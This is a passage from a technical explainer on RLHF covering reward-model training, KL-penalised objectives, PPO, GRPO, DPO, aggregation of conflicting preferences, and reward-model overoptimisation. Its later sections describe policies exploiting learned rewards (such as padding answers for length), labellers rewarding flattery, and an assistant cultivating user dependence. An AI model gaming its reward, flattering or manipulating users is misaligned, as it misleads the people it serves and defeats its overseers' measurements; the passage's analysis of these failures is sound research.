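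To save time, the InstructGPT labellers ranked between four and nine responses at once. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs. Ranking also keeps these comparisons consistent, because a single ranking can't place A above B, B above C and C above A. The researchers also used a rating scale from 1 to 7, but for evaluating the finished models.

The designer must also decide how to handle ties, because the Bradley-Terry model only gives probabilities for a win and a loss. They can discard a tied pair or count it as half a win for each response, which pulls the two scores together. Counting ties this way makes sense if the labeller found the responses equally good, but if the labeller could not judge them, it trains the reward model to score them equally without evidence that they are.

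### Training the reward model

A reward model usually starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model. The designer replaces its last layer, which gives a probability for each possible next token, with one that produces a single number. The network takes the prompt and the whole response as input, and the designer trains it with the Bradley-Terry loss. This approach assumes that one number per response can account for people's choices, including choices between responses nobody has labelled.

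The 36 pairs from a ranking of nine responses contain much less information than 36 separate judgements. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, because each response appeared in up to eight pairs. They fixed this by training on all the pairs from one prompt together, so the network processed each response only once. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for the 175-billion-parameter policy, because it needed less compute and training a larger one could be unstable.

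The InstructGPT reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by the labellers who had supplied their training data, and 69.6% of those made by other labellers. Both figures are close to the rate at which labellers agreed with one another, about 73%. In the summarisation project, doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the size of the reward model raised it by about 1.8.

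### One reward for a whole response

RLHF for language models gives one reward at the end of each response, so it can omit most of the methods used to add up rewards over time for robots and games. Ouyang and colleagues describe the task as a *bandit* problem, in which the model receives a prompt, gives one response and gets one reward, and then the episode ends.

A low score for a 200-token response doesn't show which sentence was at fault. The algorithm has to isolate the fault by comparing many responses, some with the bad sentence and some without it.

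The simplification also depends on treating a single response as the whole task. This suits summarisation, but a pleasing answer from an assistant may cause trouble ten messages later, and a reward for a single response doesn't account for that.

### The objective and its solution

Training does not simply maximise the reward model's score. The standard objective is

expected reward − β × KL(new policy, starting policy)

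where β sets the price of moving away from the starting policy. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for this KL penalty. It encourages the policy to keep trying varied responses instead of settling on one, and it keeps those responses close to the kind on which the reward model trained. A reward model is reliable only near its training data, and optimising it too hard eventually makes the responses worse.

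As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the best possible policy under this objective has a simple form:

new(y | x) = start(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here start(y | x) is the starting policy's probability for response y to prompt x, and r(x, y) is its reward. Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training reweights the starting policy by the exponential of the reward.

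Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. The starting policy gives the worse one with probability 0.9 and the better one with probability 0.1, and their rewards are 0 and 1. If β is 0.5, the worse answer's weight stays at 0.9 and the better answer's becomes 0.1 × exp(2), or about 0.74. Dividing each weight by their total gives the better answer a probability of about 0.45.

| β | Factor by which the better answer's odds rise | Its new probability |
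|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 0.9996 |

At β = 0.5, the best policy still gives the worse answer more than half the time because the KL penalty for always giving the better answer is too large. Always giving the better answer would give a reward of 1, but the KL divergence would be log(10), or 2.30, so the objective would be 1 − (0.5 × 2.30) = −0.15. The starting policy has zero divergence and scores 0.10, while the best policy, shown in the table, scores 0.25.

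The formula also implies that an answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero, whatever its reward, and that a very rare answer needs a high reward or a small β to become common. The demonstrations matter because they can make good answers more likely before this training begins.

The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. With Bradley-Terry scores, a gap of 1 means that about 73% of people prefer the better response. If the starting policy gives both responses equally often and β is 1, the trained policy will give the more popular response about 73% of the time. If β is 0.1, the trained policy will give that response more than 99.99% of the time, so a small β turns a moderate majority preference into a nearly constant choice.

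The penalty does not preserve all of the starting model's abilities. Reinforcement learning made InstructGPT worse on some standard tests, including translation and reading comprehension. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced these declines by mixing in some training on pretraining text, without lowering labellers' preference for the model.

### PPO and GRPO

Nobody can calculate the solution directly for real responses, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible text. Reinforcement learning approaches it by trial and error. Both InstructGPT and the summarisation project used *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), which repeats the following steps:

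1. The policy responds to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each response, and the program subtracts the KL penalty.
3. A *value network* predicts the reward from the text so far. The difference between the actual and predicted results is the *advantage*.
4. Training uses the advantage to raise or lower each token's probability.

PPO reuses each batch for several updates, during which the policy drifts away from the version that generated the responses. To limit the drift, PPO *clips* the change in each token's probability. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.30 when it was generated, and the limit is 20%. If the advantage is positive, the objective rewards raising the probability to 0.36 but no further.

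PPO is demanding because it uses four networks: the policy, a frozen copy of the starting policy, the reward model and the value network. GRPO removes the value network and uses the average reward of a group of responses to the same prompt as the predicted reward. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this as exploiting a language model's ability to answer the same prompt many times. A robot cannot easily return to exactly the same situation for another attempt.

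Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO usually does, can be a mistake when the rewards are noisy. Suppose 15 responses in a group of 16 get the same score and one scores higher. Its advantage will be nearly 4 whether it leads by 1 point or by 0.1, so the division can turn a small scoring error into a strong training signal. When Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a web-searching model for *Rufus-Air*, with an AI judge supplying the rewards, the version without the division did better on held-out questions at every matched check.

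### Best-of-N selection

A reward model can also improve responses without further training of the policy. In *best-of-N* selection, the policy writes N responses to a prompt, and the program returns the one with the highest reward-model score. In the example above, where the better answer has a probability of 0.1, seven attempts include it 52% of the time, and 44 attempts include it 99% of the time. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) uses the general rule that if each attempt is good with probability at least p, then (1/p) × log(1/ε) attempts are enough to keep the chance of no good response to at most ε.

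This guarantees only that a good response is available. The reward model still has to score it highest, and a larger N also makes it more likely that the samples include a bad response that the reward model scores too highly. Best-of-N is simple and leaves the policy unchanged, but it multiplies the compute needed for every answer, whereas reinforcement learning uses most of its compute once, during training.

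### DPO: removing the separate reward model

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the formula for the best policy also works in reverse. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward for which a given policy would be optimal:

r(x, y) = β log [new(y | x) / start(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The last term is unknown, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so when both responses answer the same prompt, the unknown term cancels. The probability that response A beats response B becomes

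P(A beats B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−β (log ratio of A − log ratio of B))]

where each log ratio is log [new(y | x) / start(y | x)].

The two-answer example shows the cancellation. At β = 0.5, the better answer's probability rose from 0.1 to 0.45, and the worse one's fell from 0.9 to 0.55. Multiplying their log ratios by β gives 0.75 and −0.25. These are not the original rewards of 1 and 0, but their difference is still exactly 1.

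DPO puts this probability into the usual Bradley-Terry loss and trains the language model on it directly. Each update makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one, and the adjustment is larger when the policy ranks the pair wrongly. Training does not require generating responses from the policy.

The drawback is that DPO controls only the gap between the two log ratios. If the chosen response's probability falls from 0.10 to 0.08 while the rejected one's falls from 0.10 to 0.02, the loss still improves. The lost probability must go to other responses, and a fixed set of comparisons may contain no information about them. If the policy writes new responses during training, those responses can at least be scored.

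### When a reward model and fresh samples help

In theory, DPO and RLHF reach the same policy from the same data if both find their exact optimum and if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of preferences, including the right one. In practice, the results differ. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat PPO on summaries, dialogue and sentiment control, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), a larger comparison on identical data, found that PPO scored an average of 1.3 points higher on reasoning, 2.9 on coding and 2.3 on safety, but 2.5 points lower on truthfulness.

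PPO differs from DPO in several ways, so these comparisons do not identify the cause. Lanchantin and colleagues started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and varied how often it generated new responses, while keeping the source of the rewards the same. For ordinary user requests, a reward model selected the best and worst responses to form each pair, while for mathematics a program checked the answers.

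| Training | Win rate on user requests (AlpacaEval) | Accuracy in mathematics (Math500) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| DPO on responses from the starting model | 53.2% | 53.7% |
| DPO, response generator updated every 10 steps | 81.6% | 57.2% |
| DPO, response generator updated every step | 83.1% | 58.7% |
| GRPO | 75.2% | 58.1% |

Fresh responses made a much larger difference than the choice between DPO and GRPO. The generator did not have to be fully up to date, so responses could be generated in large batches, which is more efficient. An AI judge decided the win rates, so the size of the gain on user requests is less certain than the size of the gain in mathematics.

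These fresh responses contain no new human judgements, yet training on them can still improve the policy. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on the same summary comparisons that they used for ordinary DPO. They then had the policy write 25 summaries per post and paired the ones that the reward model scored highest and lowest. Training on these new pairs beat ordinary DPO, even though a reward model cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons that trained it.

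Swamy and colleagues suggest that recognising a good summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model can learn the simpler skill from limited data, and reinforcement learning then has to search only among policies that do well on some simple reward. In support, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy selected summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy. Nearly tripling the number of prompts hardly helped, which counts against the idea that the policy just needed more examples. All this evidence comes from one task, and they present their explanation as the one with the least evidence against it.

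Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) separated the reward model's contribution from that of fresh samples in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*. They trained an explicit preference model on a fixed set of comparisons, then trained the policy on a mix of the recorded winners and the model's probabilities, such as a 70% chance that A is better. This method generated no new responses, but it performed nearly as well as repeated rounds of DPO with fresh samples and took about 42% less training time. Fresh samples therefore seem to account for only part of the advantage, and the rest seems to come from a model that estimates preferences better than the policy does.

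That advantage disappears if the reward model is bad. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) prove that RLHF does at least as well as DPO when the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy cannot represent the best behaviour. They also prove that DPO does at least as well as RLHF when the policy is capable enough but the reward model is not. The results of small experiments with a 774-million-parameter model matched both predictions.

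They also analyse how much data each method needs, using an artificial task with two-token responses. If only k of d features affect the reward, the reward model's error with n comparisons can shrink in proportion to k log(d)/n, while DPO's shrinks in proportion to d/n. With 10 relevant features out of 1,000, k log(d) is about 69, while d is 1,000. The better rate assumes a method of fitting the reward that is hard to compute, and the practical alternative has a weaker guarantee. The reason for the difference applies beyond this task, because a policy has to learn how each token affects everything that may follow, whereas a reward model only has to judge the finished text.

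DPO remains attractive when fresh samples take a lot of resources to generate. *OffSeeker* (2026) applies it to agents that carry out long research tasks on the web, where every new attempt takes many searches. Pairing the two best attempts at each task with the two worst produced about 21,000 training pairs that could be reused without running the agent again.

### Preference training in a 2026 recipe

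Commercial developers seldom publish their full training methods, but Chang and colleagues document an eight-stage recipe from Amazon. It starts with GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open model with 106 billion parameters. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning on about 9 million examples, followed by reinforcement learning for reasoning, coding and instruction following. Three further stages teach the model to use tools, write software as an agent and search the web, and RLHF comes last.

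The order of the rewards depends largely on how easily a model could exploit each one. A program that checks a mathematical answer is hard to exploit, so the researchers use such rewards early. They consider a learned reward for open-ended writing the easiest to exploit, so they use it last, which limits how long the model trains on it.

The RLHF stage was meant only to fix two problems left by earlier training. The model's answers had grown longer without becoming correspondingly more useful, and no earlier stage had explicitly checked the final answers for harmful or incoherent content. The researchers used GRPO with a penalty for excessive length, choosing it over DPO so that the reward would apply to the model's own current responses.

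This stage used rewards from an existing open reward model and prompts from a public dataset of human preferences, but it did not use the choices recorded in that dataset. It collected no new human feedback, so human judgement affected the training only through the data used to train the reward model.

RLHF raised the model's win rate from 83.1% to 89.1% on a set of difficult user requests, and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. Its scores on the other benchmarks the researchers monitored changed by at most 1.3 points. An AI judge decided the win rates, and during training the researchers also tracked the reward model's scores on prompts from the same benchmark. The result is stronger evidence that the model's style improved than that its responses became closer to what users would want. Even after RLHF, the model did worse at creative writing than the version released by GLM's developer,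 which scored 60.3%.

Other recipes move or omit the preference stage. The Tülu 3 recipe, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes it, applies DPO after supervised fine-tuning and before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) has no separate preference stage and follows fine-tuning with 200 steps of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Lambert treats RLHF as one part of a larger process, mainly responsible for style and for subtle preferences that are hard to measure.

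### Testing the pipeline

As a language model's behaviour changes during training, people should also compare the kinds of responses it has recently started to write. Scoring these responses with the old reward model cannot correct that reward model's mistakes. The agent that kept its Pong rally going indefinitely needed fresh comparisons for the same reason.

A measure of summary quality can stop working as the policy improves. Stiennon and colleagues tested ROUGE, a standard score based on word overlap with a reference summary. It agreed with labellers about 57% of the time on summaries from the fine-tuned models, but only about 50% of the time, the level of chance, on summaries from the model trained with human feedback. Their reward model still agreed with labellers on 62% of these. A reward model can also lose accuracy as the policy improves, so teams should keep testing it on the current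 policy's responses.

Final evaluation should use people and prompts that played no part in training. Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on prompts from customers whose data they had not used in training, and hired a separate group of labellers for some of the comparisons. These labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original group did. But they came from the same hiring services, so their agreement is limited evidence of what the wider public would prefer.

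Accuracy on held-out comparisons is a useful first test of a reward model. In the experiments by Swamy and colleagues, reward models that predicted held-out preferences better also selected better summaries in best-of-N sampling. But a reward model that is accurate on average can still have a bias that training will exploit. When labellers improved summaries with small edits, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model of Stiennon and colleagues scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, and people preferred it 84.1% of the time. When the edit made the summary shorter, the figures were 62.6% for the reward model and 76.4% for people. A policy trained against this reward model would therefore have an incentive to write summaries that are too long.

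Teams should therefore also train a policy against the reward model, or at least try best-of-N selection, and have people judge the results. Of the three preference datasets Chang and colleagues considered, HelpSteer3 showed the widest average gap between the reward model's scores for chosen and rejected responses, which suggested that the reward model could judge responses to its prompts well. But when they trained a policy on those prompts, the reward rose slowly and the policy became worse at scientific reasoning and following instructions.

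## When people's preferences do not fit one reward

The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A reward model treats their disagreements as noise around one true score for each response, but they can have different causes. A labeller may have changed their mind, two labellers may want different things, or one may have judged helpfulness and the other safety, and the data don't show which criterion each used. Even when everyone agrees, the response they prefer may be bad for them. Collecting more labels of the same kind solves only the problem of labellers changing their minds, and only if those changes are random.

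### One person's inconsistent answers

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated some of their comparisons after three days. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. When their first preference was only slight, they preferred the same response again in 17 of 29 comparisons (59%).

The Bradley-Terry model can handle some inconsistency, since it treats a choice that someone makes 75% of the time as a mild preference. But Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some answers do not reflect any preference. In one dataset, a person rated the same exchange, a "Hello" answered with a polite greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In another, one person rated the harmfulness of two differently worded requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0.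 Across three pairs of requests with equivalent meanings, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

These errors may not average out as random ones would. The less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the rest, and removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. The remaining verdicts are not necessarily better, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 will look consistent however little thought they give it. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model.

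Consistency checks also fail to detect when labellers understand the question differently. One labeller may always read "helpful" as "informative" and another as "emotionally supportive", and both will give stable answers. Clearer instructions might remove their disagreement, whereas fitting a separate reward function to each labeller would preserve the misunderstanding.

### A cycle that no scores can fit

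Real disagreement can defeat a reward even if every person is perfectly consistent. Suppose three equally large groups rank three responses as follows.

| Group | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer response A to B, groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A. So A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two groups to one. This is a *Condorcet cycle*, named after the French mathematician who described it in the 1780s.

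The Bradley-Terry model predicts the first two results only if A's score exceeds B's by log 2, or 0.69, and B's exceeds C's by the same amount. A's score then exceeds C's by 1.39, which implies that A beats C 80% of the time, but A actually does so 33% of the time. These scores have an average loss of 0.81 per comparison. Equal scores predict 50% for every pair and have a loss of 0.693, the lowest any scores can achieve. A model that stored a separate probability for each pair would have a loss of 0.637.

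When the rewards are equal, training does not favour any of the three responses. That may be the right outcome. If each group values its best response at 2, its middle one at 1 and its worst at 0, all three responses have the same average value. The equal rewards then describe average welfare correctly, even though they predict the comparisons badly.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that a reward can represent the majority's preferences if and only if those preferences contain no Condorcet cycle. They also show that if at least three people rank the responses at random, under a fairly general model of randomness, the probability that some responses form a cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. This result doesn't show how often cycles matter in practice, because real rankings are not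 random and a cycle among three poor responses would do little harm.

A reward model may miss a cycle in people's preferences. It turns each response into a set of features, called a *representation*, and calculates a score from them, so responses with identical features get identical scores. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) divides the loss that a better model could avoid, about 0.06 in the example, into the *embedding loss*, which comes from treating different responses as the same, and the *agreement cost*, which comes from conflicts among the responses that the model can tell apart.

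They illustrate this with the same cycle. Suppose A has the features (1, 0), B has (0, 1) and C has (1, 1). If the model uses only the first feature, it cannot distinguish A from C. A beats B two-thirds of the time and C beats B one-third of the time, so together they beat B exactly half the time. Equal scores fit these pooled preferences exactly, and the whole 0.06 is embedding loss. If the model uses both features, it can distinguish all three responses and the cycle appears. The best scores are still equal, but the 0.06 is now agreement cost.

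Dong and colleagues found the same shift in artificial data, ratings of jokes and rankings of sushi. As representations became more detailed, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. Extra detail should not make the best possible fit worse, since a reward function need not use it. The total therefore probably rose because the fitting was imperfect or because the more detailed representations did not simply add detail to the previous ones. It is more certain that a reward model with better representations of the responses will still be unable to fit some of the comparisons.

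### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Hidden context* is anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the labeller was or which instructions they had. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) showed that a reward model trained on such choices ranks options by their average win rate, if the data cover every pair of options equally often and the model can give each option any score. This is the same ranking that the *Borda count* gives, a voting rule in which each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it.

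This is because, at the best fit, each option's total predicted wins equal its total actual wins. Raising an option's score raises its predicted wins against every opponent, so the option with more actual wins must have the higher score.

Responses can rank differently by average win rate than by average welfare. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions and could mention Pell Grants, which are financial aid for students from poorer families. The utilities below are invented, and each student always chooses the response with the higher utility.

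| | Grant information | Essay advice | Vague reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for richer students (80%) | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Utility for poorer students (20%) | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Average utility | 6.0 | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| Average win rate | 60% | 90% | 0% |

Grant information has the highest average utility, but the reward model scores essay advice highest. The comparisons don't show how much the poorer students need the information. Those students would have made the same choices if they valued it at only 3, in which case its average utility would be 4.6 and essay advice would be the better response. No method can distinguish these two situations using only the choices.

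The Borda count can disagree with majority rule. Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the others, so A's average win rate is 60%. But B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, for an average of 70%. A reward model that follows the Borda count therefore ranks B first. It would rank A first if C were not in the data, so the result depends partly on which losing responses the designer included.

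It also gives people a reason to lie. If A's supporters claim their ranking is A > C > B, then B's average falls to 40%, C's rises to 50%, and A comes first with 60%.

If hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to the utility of every option, ranking the options by win rate generally gives the same order as ranking them by average utility. The two orders can differ when one group cares much more about some options than other groups do.

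### Distributions instead of single scores

One way to handle hidden context is to have the reward model predict a range of scores for each response. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a dataset from Anthropic in which some labellers had chosen the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. They then gave the reward models pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to *jailbreak* prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help.

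| Reward model | Scores the harmful response higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both kinds of label | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, both kinds of label | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, using its low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from scoring each response by the 1st percentile of its predicted distribution, which penalises responses that are very helpful by one standard and harmful by the other. Predicting a distribution did not help by itself. The method worked without information about which standard each label reflected. The researchers scored prepared responses and did not train a chatbot on the new reward, so they did not test whether a policy would learn to exploit it.

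Predicting a distribution lowered accuracy on helpfulness by two percentage points here, and using the low end of that distribution did not lower accuracy further. Using the low end could still do harm elsewhere, because it penalises any response that people disagree about, including a political joke that most users would enjoy. A wide distribution also shows only that people disagree, not who disagrees or why.

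### How much average utility can training lose?

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much utility can be lost, at worst, by learning from comparisons. An alignment method's *distortion* is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility that any permitted policy could achieve to the average utility of the policy the method produces. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that people may get only half the average utility they could have had.

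The analysis assumes that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that averaging them across people makes sense. It also assumes that each person compares responses according to their own Bradley-Terry model, with the same β for everyone, where β is again the reliability of people's choices rather than the penalty weight on KL divergence. The main results also assume unlimited data from a random sample of users, a finite list of responses to a single prompt, and a policy that can take any form within a limit on KL divergence.

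If each person makes one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

This is 1.08 when β is 1, 2.53 when β is 5 and 5.0 when β is 10. More reliable choices make the problem worse because they reveal less about how strong each preference is.

A numerical example shows where the loss comes from. Suppose β is 5 and 20% of people give one special response a utility of 1 and every other response 0. The remaining 80% give the special response 0 and every other response 0.1. The minority chooses the special response 99.3% of the time and the majority chooses it 37.8% of the time, so overall it wins almost exactly half its comparisons. Comparisons between the other responses also split evenly. Since every comparison is close to 50–50, no method can find the special response except by luck. Yet its average utility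 is 0.2, compared with 0.08 for every other response.

If each person makes several comparisons, a method could in principle look for patterns in who chose what. Standard RLHF does not do this and is subject to the same bound.

RLHF also has weaker guarantees. Without a limit on KL divergence, its distortion is at most the square of the bound above (6.4 when β is 5), and for large β it can be at least about β. With a limit, its distortion can grow exponentially with β.

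Such cases arise when the comparisons include many responses that the policy will rarely write. Suppose β is still 5. A majority of 97% gives A, B and C utilities of 0.2, 0 and 1, and the other 3% give them 0, 1 and 0. The starting policy writes A and B equally often and almost never writes C. The limit on KL divergence keeps C rare, so the choice that matters is between A, with an average utility of 0.19, and B, with 0.03. In a direct comparison, A would beat B about 71% of the time. But if nearly all the comparisons are with C, the rewards for A and B depend mainly on how often each beats C, which is 3.2% of the time for A and 3.6% for B. RLHF then gives B the higher reward and loses more than four-fifths of the available utility.

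Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can perform when the compared responses come from the starting policy. Their result still adds to the case for collecting comparisons of a policy's own responses. The bounds describe worst cases, though, and do not estimate how much utility users of any existing chatbot have lost.

### Nash learning from human feedback

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) replaces the single score with a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. Training becomes a game between two policies, each trained to produce responses that people prefer to the other's. The solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, where neither policy can do better by changing alone.

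In the cycle of A, B and C, a policy that always gives A loses two-thirds of the time to one that always gives C. A policy that gives each response a third of the time wins half its comparisons against any opponent, so it is the equilibrium. The preference model also describes the cycle better than three equal scores do, because it records all three two-to-one majorities.

Gölz and colleagues prove that this method achieves the lowest distortion any method can guarantee under their assumptions, regardless of how the designer chose the pairs to compare. When β is 5, average utility is at least 39% of the best possible. The proof relies on the fact that the equilibrium policy does at least as well in comparisons as any permitted opponent, including the policy with the highest average utility.

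However, the method protects minorities only in some cases. Liu and colleagues show that, when the KL penalty is negligible, the equilibrium mixes several responses only if no response beats every other by a majority. In the grant example, essay advice beats every other response, so the policy would always give it, and the poorer students would be no better off than with RLHF. The designer also has to solve a game and train a model that compares pairs of responses, and no longer has one score per response to inspect. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes that a KL penalty at least ensures that the game has only one equilibrium.

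### Group rewards and voting rules

A chatbot that has data on which students are poorer can give them grant information and everyone else essay advice. This raises average utility in the example to (0.8 × 6) + (0.2 × 10) = 6.8, higher than any single response can achieve.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend Nash learning to groups that may overlap. A user might belong to one group by age and another by occupation but can receive only one policy, so training a separate policy for each group would not work. Their method learns one policy that depends on a user's groups and gives every group the same worst-case guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. In the worst-off group, the best fixed choice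 had on average 1.08 times the utility of the learned policy and 1.28 times the utility of the policy from ordinary Nash learning.

The method needs to know each user's groups during training and afterwards, which may be intrusive when the groups are based on income or health. Small groups also need a lot of data. Reaching the same statistical error takes ten times as many comparisons in total for a group that makes up 1% of users as for one that makes up 10%. What suits a user's group may still harm someone else.

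A designer can instead openly choose a rule for combining preferences, drawing on *social choice theory*, the study of collective decisions. A rule that favours the worst-off group would select grant information, because its lowest utility is 5, compared with 2 for essay advice. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) suggest that copyright holders might have a veto over copying their work, and that the people most exposed to a harm might have more say in judging it. Dong and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) showed that reweighting the Bradley-Terry loss can make a reward respect majority and unanimous preferences.

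Each rule has a drawback. Helping the worst-off group requires information about how much people care, which comparisons may not provide. Kenneth Arrow proved in the 1950s that, with three or more options, no rule for combining rankings satisfies a short list of attractive conditions. One condition, which the Borda count violates, is that the order of A and B should not depend on C. An explicit rule therefore still involves compromises, as RLHF does, but people can see which compromise the designer made and argue about it.

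### Should preferences be the target?

All these methods assume that the aim is to satisfy people's preferences. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that most never define values and use "preferences" as a substitute. But people can prefer what is bad for them. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) points out that people say they want accurate answers but, when judging responses, favour those that fit their beliefs. The same tendency can lead them to reward flattery.

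Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should instead follow standards suited to its role. They accept that a learned reward can work for a narrow task such as planning a trip, where people will trade cost against comfort. An assistant that helps someone for years is different, because that person's preferences will change, will sometimes conflict and may be incomplete. A good assistant would admit uncertainty about what the person wants and help them think through a hard choice without pretending one option is best. It would also refuse to harm others on the person's behalf.

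Part of their case is that RLHF already works this way. The InstructGPT labellers judged whether responses to other people's requests were helpful, truthful and harmless, rather than choosing responses for their own use. On this view, the labellers' choices are evidence about a standard, and treating them as the goal is a mistake.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that when people disagree about the standards, those affected should negotiate standards that nobody could reasonably reject. They expect people to agree more easily on a few principles than on how to weigh everyone's utilities in every situation.

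A defender of preferences can answer that the relevant preferences are those people would have with better information and more reflection, and that a system could aim at these. Someone who rewards a comforting falsehood, for example, would probably not want it if they knew it was false. For groups, the defender can appeal to a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that every person and the AI system satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and share the same beliefs, and that the system prefers whatever everyone prefers. The system's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. Harsanyi argued that the weights should be equal, because someone who did not know which person they would be should assign the same probability to being each one.

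The defender can also ask what gives the role standards their authority, if not what people would want on reflection. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a copyright veto could be justified as a policy everyone would prefer once they understood its effects. In such cases, the two views may lead to the same behaviour.

Different standards for judging an assistant can give different results when the assistant changes what people want. Suppose an assistant gradually makes a user dependent on it, and the user comes to prefer being dependent. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that a test of satisfied preferences cannot distinguish this from respectful help. Better information may not settle the matter either, because the user may know all the relevant facts both before and after the change. A standard that forbids manipulation has the advantage of giving an answer, but people would still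 have to judge whether a particular response was manipulative, and labellers who read "helpful" differently may disagree about that too.

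## What happens when a learned reward is optimised hard

Even if everyone agreed on which responses were best, a reward model trained on their comparisons would still make mistakes. Learning a reward saves the designer from writing it down, but the designer still specifies it indirectly by choosing the examples, the judges and the judges' instructions.

A learned reward can be wrong because the model mispredicts what the judges would choose, or because the judges choose badly. Training on more comparisons reduces the prediction errors, but it also makes the model reproduce the judges' mistakes more accurately.

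### Why optimisation selects for errors

Suppose the score a reward model gives a response is the response's true quality plus a random error. In a response picked at random, the error averages zero. In the highest-scoring of a thousand responses, it is probably positive, because a lucky error helped that response to win. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the case where quality and error are independent and both follow bell curves. If both also average zero,

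expected quality = score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If quality and error have equal variance, a response that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2. If the variance of the error is three times the variance of quality, the expected quality is 1.

In this simple case, harder optimisation improves quality less than the scores predict, but it does no harm, because a higher score still means higher expected quality. Quality can fall if the reward model's errors get worse as the policy moves away from the model's training data. For example, if the longer answer was always better in the comparisons, the reward model may learn to always score longer answers higher. Training then pushes the policy to write longer answers even after the extra length has stopped helping. Gao and colleagues call this *overoptimisation* and relate it to Goodhart's law, the principle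 that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

### The overoptimisation curves

Measuring overoptimisation with people would take a very large number of labels, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model instead. This "gold" model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers used most of these labels to train proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, then optimised a policy against each proxy. The gold model could score every new response, so they could see when the proxy's score diverged from the "true" score.

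The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed these curves:

best-of-N selection: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

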